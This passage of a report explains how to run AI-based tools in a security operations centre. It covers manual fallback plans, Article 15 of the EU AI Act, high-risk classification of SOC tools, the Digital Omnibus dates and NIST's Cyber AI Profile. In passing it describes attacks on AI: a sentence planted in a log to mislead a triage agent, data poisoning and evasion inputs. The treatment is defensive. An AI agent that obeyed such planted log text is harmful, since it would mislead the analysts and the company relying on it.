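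Analysts can't take over the agent's whole workload. In the capacity example, they could read only 2% of the alerts it receives. The company should prepare a second, higher threshold for this situation and measure in advance how much recall that threshold would lose.

The last group of machines to receive an update should include those that staff need for recovery, such as the SIEM, the backup servers and some administrators' workstations. These will still work if the update crashes the first group.

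The manual procedure should be available on paper. It needs the names and phone numbers of people who are authorised to disconnect a server, emergency passwords that work without the company's log-in system, and instructions for repairing a computer that crashes whenever it starts. It should also explain how to switch off all automatic responses at once. Existing blocks should stay in place until someone has reviewed them, because an attacker may have caused the failure to remove them. The company can practise by switching off the triage agent for an afternoon twice a year and counting how many simulated attacks the analysts still find.

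## What laws and standards require of these tools

Some of the precautions that companies take voluntarily, such as backup plans and limits on what a tool learns from its own output, also appear in law. The EU's AI Act calls the maker of an AI system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, and it places most of the technical duties on the provider. A company that builds its own detector and puts it into service is both, so it has to assess the detector as a provider would.

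Laws, guidelines and standards also differ in legal force. The articles of an EU regulation are binding. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain the purpose of the rules but create no duties of their own. Guidelines set out how the European Commission interprets the law. Technical standards and frameworks from NIST, the US standards institute, are voluntary. The treatment of SOC tools under the AI Act depends heavily on a recital and on draft guidelines, so it is less certain than rules set out in the articles.

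### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for systems that the act classifies as high-risk. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, has five paragraphs:

1. The system must reach an "appropriate level" of all three qualities and perform consistently throughout its life. A detector whose recall fell from 90% to 50% in six months would be hard to reconcile with this, although the article doesn't define how large a fall is acceptable.
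2. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
3. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the relevant metrics.
4. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both its own and those in its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation.
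5. The system must resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

Paragraph 4 deals mainly with accidents and paragraph 5 with attacks. A replay with missing logs could serve as evidence for paragraph 4, and an evasion test for paragraph 5. The attacks in paragraph 5 largely match those in NIST's taxonomy. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it describes evasion as an input designed to cause a mistake, and a sentence planted in a log to mislead a triage agent fits that description.

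If a detector that learns from analysts' decisions were high-risk, the feedback-loop rule would require its provider to have a safeguard, such as training it only on alerts that someone investigated.

Article 15 is much less clear about how well a tool must perform. It doesn't name the metrics a provider must use or require recall and the false-positive rate to come from the same threshold. The vendor of the detector that raised 10,000 false alarms a day in the capacity example could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.9%, though a buyer could argue that accuracy isn't a "relevant" metric when attacks are so rare.

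The required level of effort also varies. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" would require a provider to add a backup for every component, whatever the cost, while paragraph 5 requires only security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and notes that earlier research had paid them little attention.

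### How a tool becomes high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Cybersecurity is not one of them, so a SOC tool is high-risk under Annex III only if its purpose falls within one of those eight.

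The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how to apply the list. Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't change the classification, because the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that only improves work a person has already completed. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, because the European Commission would assess components that work together towards a listed purpose, including AI agents, as one system.

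### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure seems the most likely area to include a SOC tool. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all be met. The provider must intend the system to be a safety component. The system must help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or an electricity, gas, heating or water supply. The organisation using it must have "critical entity" status under a separate EU directive.

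Under the EU AI Act, a safety component of critical infrastructure directly protects that infrastructure from physical harm, such as a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. Recital 55, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes", so most SOC tools at a power company would not be high-risk.

Two examples that McCann FitzGerald takes from the guidelines show how fine the distinction can be. AI that monitors an electricity grid's networks for cyberattacks is not high-risk, but AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk. Both could use the same kind of autoencoder, which can't distinguish anomalies caused by an intruder from those caused by a failing transformer. A vendor that sold one product for both purposes could no longer claim that it was solely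 for cybersecurity.

Under the third condition, the same product can be high-risk at one company and not at another. A company doesn't have to tell the vendor that it is a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald notes that the company can instead require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents. A critical entity that buys a tool with both purposes should do this, because the vendor may otherwise have no reason to think the rules apply.

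A security tool that responds automatically could cause physical harm by wrongly disconnecting a control server, even if it isn't meant to prevent such harm. The act's general definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people or property. In its guidance on regulated products, the European Commission gives the example of software that manages a lift's doors for efficiency but could injure someone if it malfunctioned. For critical infrastructure, however, recital 55 and the draft guidelines focus on what a component is meant to protect, so a cybersecurity tool that can isolate servers is probably still not a safety component.

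The answer could differ for a security tool built into a regulated product. Suppose a manufacturer puts an AI malware detector into an infusion pump, and a false alarm could stop the pump. The detector's failure would endanger a patient, and the manufacturer probably could not rely on a recital about critical infrastructure. The detector would be high-risk only if the pump also needed a third-party conformity assessment.

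### Monitoring that affects employees

User-behaviour models are harder to classify because they score people, and Annex III includes systems intended for managing work-related relationships. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, says that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person makes the final decision. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* lists automated risk flags among the outputs that can have this influence if decision-makers rely on them systematically.

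Suppose a vendor sells a model that finds stolen accounts, and only the SOC sees the scores. The model is probably not high-risk, because its purpose is security. If the vendor adds a dashboard that ranks employees by risk for managers to use in appraisals or dismissals, the product probably becomes high-risk, even though the calculation may be the same.

The second version couldn't use the exemption either, because scoring how far each person departs from their habits is very likely profiling under EU data protection law. Profiling removes the exemption for systems already on the Annex III list, but it doesn't add systems to the list. The version that only finds stolen accounts can therefore profile people and still not be high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the rule, that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, is too broad if read on its own.

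The case is harder if the vendor sells the model only for security but the personnel department asks the SOC for an employee's score. The draft guidelines classify a system by the provider's intended purpose, which hasn't changed. Yet the employee may face the same consequences as under the second version, from a tool that nobody assessed for employment decisions. The company should take legal advice before allowing this use.

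A model that scores employees' behaviour also calls for caution in practice, because most of its alerts may be false and employees with irregular habits trigger a disproportionate share of them. If a company has to investigate someone, the original records of what that person did are better evidence than the model's score.

The table applies the draft guidelines to several typical tools.

| Tool and intended purpose | Likely class | Main reason |
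|---|---|---|
| File classifier on office computers | Not high-risk | Its purpose is not on the list |
| Network detector that looks for intruders at an electricity supplier | Not high-risk | It is solely for cybersecurity |
| Similar detector that monitors grid stability | High-risk if the supplier is a critical entity | It protects the physical grid |
| User-behaviour model that finds stolen accounts | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is security |
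| User-behaviour model that ranks staff for their managers | Probably high-risk | It influences employment decisions |
| Triage agent that can isolate office computers | Probably not high-risk | Its power to act doesn't put it on the list |

As the last row shows, the categories have little to do with the risks to a SOC. Article 15 may not apply at all to an agent that could disconnect half the company's computers, even though it applies to a model that only produces a ranking.

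### Duties for tools that are not high-risk

A few parts of the AI Act apply to SOC tools whatever their class. One is the duty of providers and deployers to address AI literacy, the skills staff need to make informed decisions about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it. For a SOC, one such measure would be a practice queue with planted errors.

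According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), people must also be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It could matter for a triage agent that messages an employee to ask whether they just logged in from another country.

The act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, with limited exceptions. A product that analysed employees' faces or voices to find resentful insiders could break this ban. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

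### When the high-risk rules apply

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as a model that ranks staff, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as a detector inside a medical device.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It may be difficult to tell when the design of a machine learning system has changed significantly. Retraining a detector on new files each month changes which files it flags but arguably not its design, whereas replacing the language model behind a triage agent looks more like a design change. A company that buys a high-risk tool in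 2027 should ask the vendor which future updates would bring the tool under the act.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the act's matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management at AI providers. The others are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet defines an "appropriate level" of robustness.

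Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the publication of standards. Providers may therefore have to comply with Article 15 before there is an agreed way to measure compliance.

### Product security and the duty to monitor

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, whether or not they use AI. If a high-risk AI system meets that Act's essential requirements, the law treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

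This shortcut doesn't cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, which the European Commission's *Recital 77* leaves unchanged. The difference matters for detectors because a product can be well protected against tampering and still miss half of all new malware. A declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act is therefore not evidence of a detector's recall on a SOC's own network.

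Neither law is mainly concerned with whether a company monitors its network. For organisations within their scope, monitoring and detection duties come from Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and from Article 10 of DORA, the EU's financial-sector resilience law. These duties fall on the organisation, so a bank can't leave them to the vendor of its detector. They apply however the AI Act classifies the tool.

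### NIST's draft profile

US guidance deals more directly with AI in SOCs. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend") and resisting attacks that use AI ("Thwart"). NIST published this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026.

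"Defend" covers most of the tools a SOC would use. The draft describes AI that sorts through large numbers of alerts to separate real threats from noise, and suggests what to do during an attack. It also describes behaviour analytics that reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, automatic lockdown, and help with writing incident reports.

Megas and colleagues also acknowledge that AI can make mistakes, give wrong answers with confidence and be manipulated. They advise organisations to keep evaluating whether AI capabilities are mature enough for their needs. This is sound advice, but the description of "Defend" doesn't specify what recall, false-positive rate or evasion rate would count as mature.

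One of the draft's examples is teams experimenting with several agents that coordinate a defence and check one another's work. AIDA's reviewing components reduced false alarms but didn't catch more attacks, so a SOC should measure what a checking agent contributes before relying on it.

The "Secure" material also applies to these tools, since a triage agent that defends the network is itself an AI system that needs protection. The draft advises organisations to protect AI systems from adversarial inputs and to maintain the quality and integrity of their data. A SOC that read only the "Defend" material would miss this advice, which is relevant to prompt injection and poisoning. NIST is also developing a companion series of more detailed security controls, with separate sets for predictive AI, generative AI, and single or multiple agents.

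At a January 2026 workshop on NIST's Cyber AI Profile, participants raised the need for consistent terms, more specific guidance and a profile that would remain stable over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. By November it had renamed the project the Cyber SI Profile (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), but the profile has not yet reached its next stage.

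In NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, "SI" appears simply to replace "AI", since the profile uses "Generative SI" for ordinary models that produce text or images. The new name therefore doesn't seem to restrict the profile to more advanced systems. In November NIST was still reviewing comments on the preliminary draft, although it had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. A company can use the current text as a checklist but shouldn't require compliance with it in a contract, because the content may still change.

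Other voluntary texts include EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, and the guidance on AI agents that CISA and partner agencies issued in May 2026. Following either may improve a tool's security, but it does not give the provider the AI Act's presumption of compliance, because the only harmonised standard so far covers quality management.

### Comparing the requirements

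Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to decide what level of robustness is appropriate and be ready to defend that decision to the authorities, while NIST's draft lets the organisation that uses the tool decide whether it is good enough. For most SOC tools, which are not high-risk, a binding figure for robustness will therefore exist only if the buyer and the vendor write one into their contract.

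The table compares these two texts. A company covered by NIS2 or DORA also has to meet their requirements, and a manufacturer also has to meet those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | NIST's preliminary draft, mainly "Defend" |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary and unfinished |
| Main addressee | The provider | Any organisation that builds or uses AI |
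| Testing | Declare accuracy and its metrics; Article 15 prescribes no particular test | Keep evaluating whether the AI is mature enough |
| Logging | In provisions separate from Article 15 | Monitoring of users and systems is listed as a use of AI |
| Human oversight | Required by Article 14 | AI supports analysts; some teams are trying agents that act |
| Updates | Consistent performance throughout the system's life; limits on feedback loops | AI can help manage changes in configuration |
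| Incident reporting | In a separate section on serious incidents | AI can help write reports |
| Level of robustness | "Appropriate", with no number | Left to the organisation |
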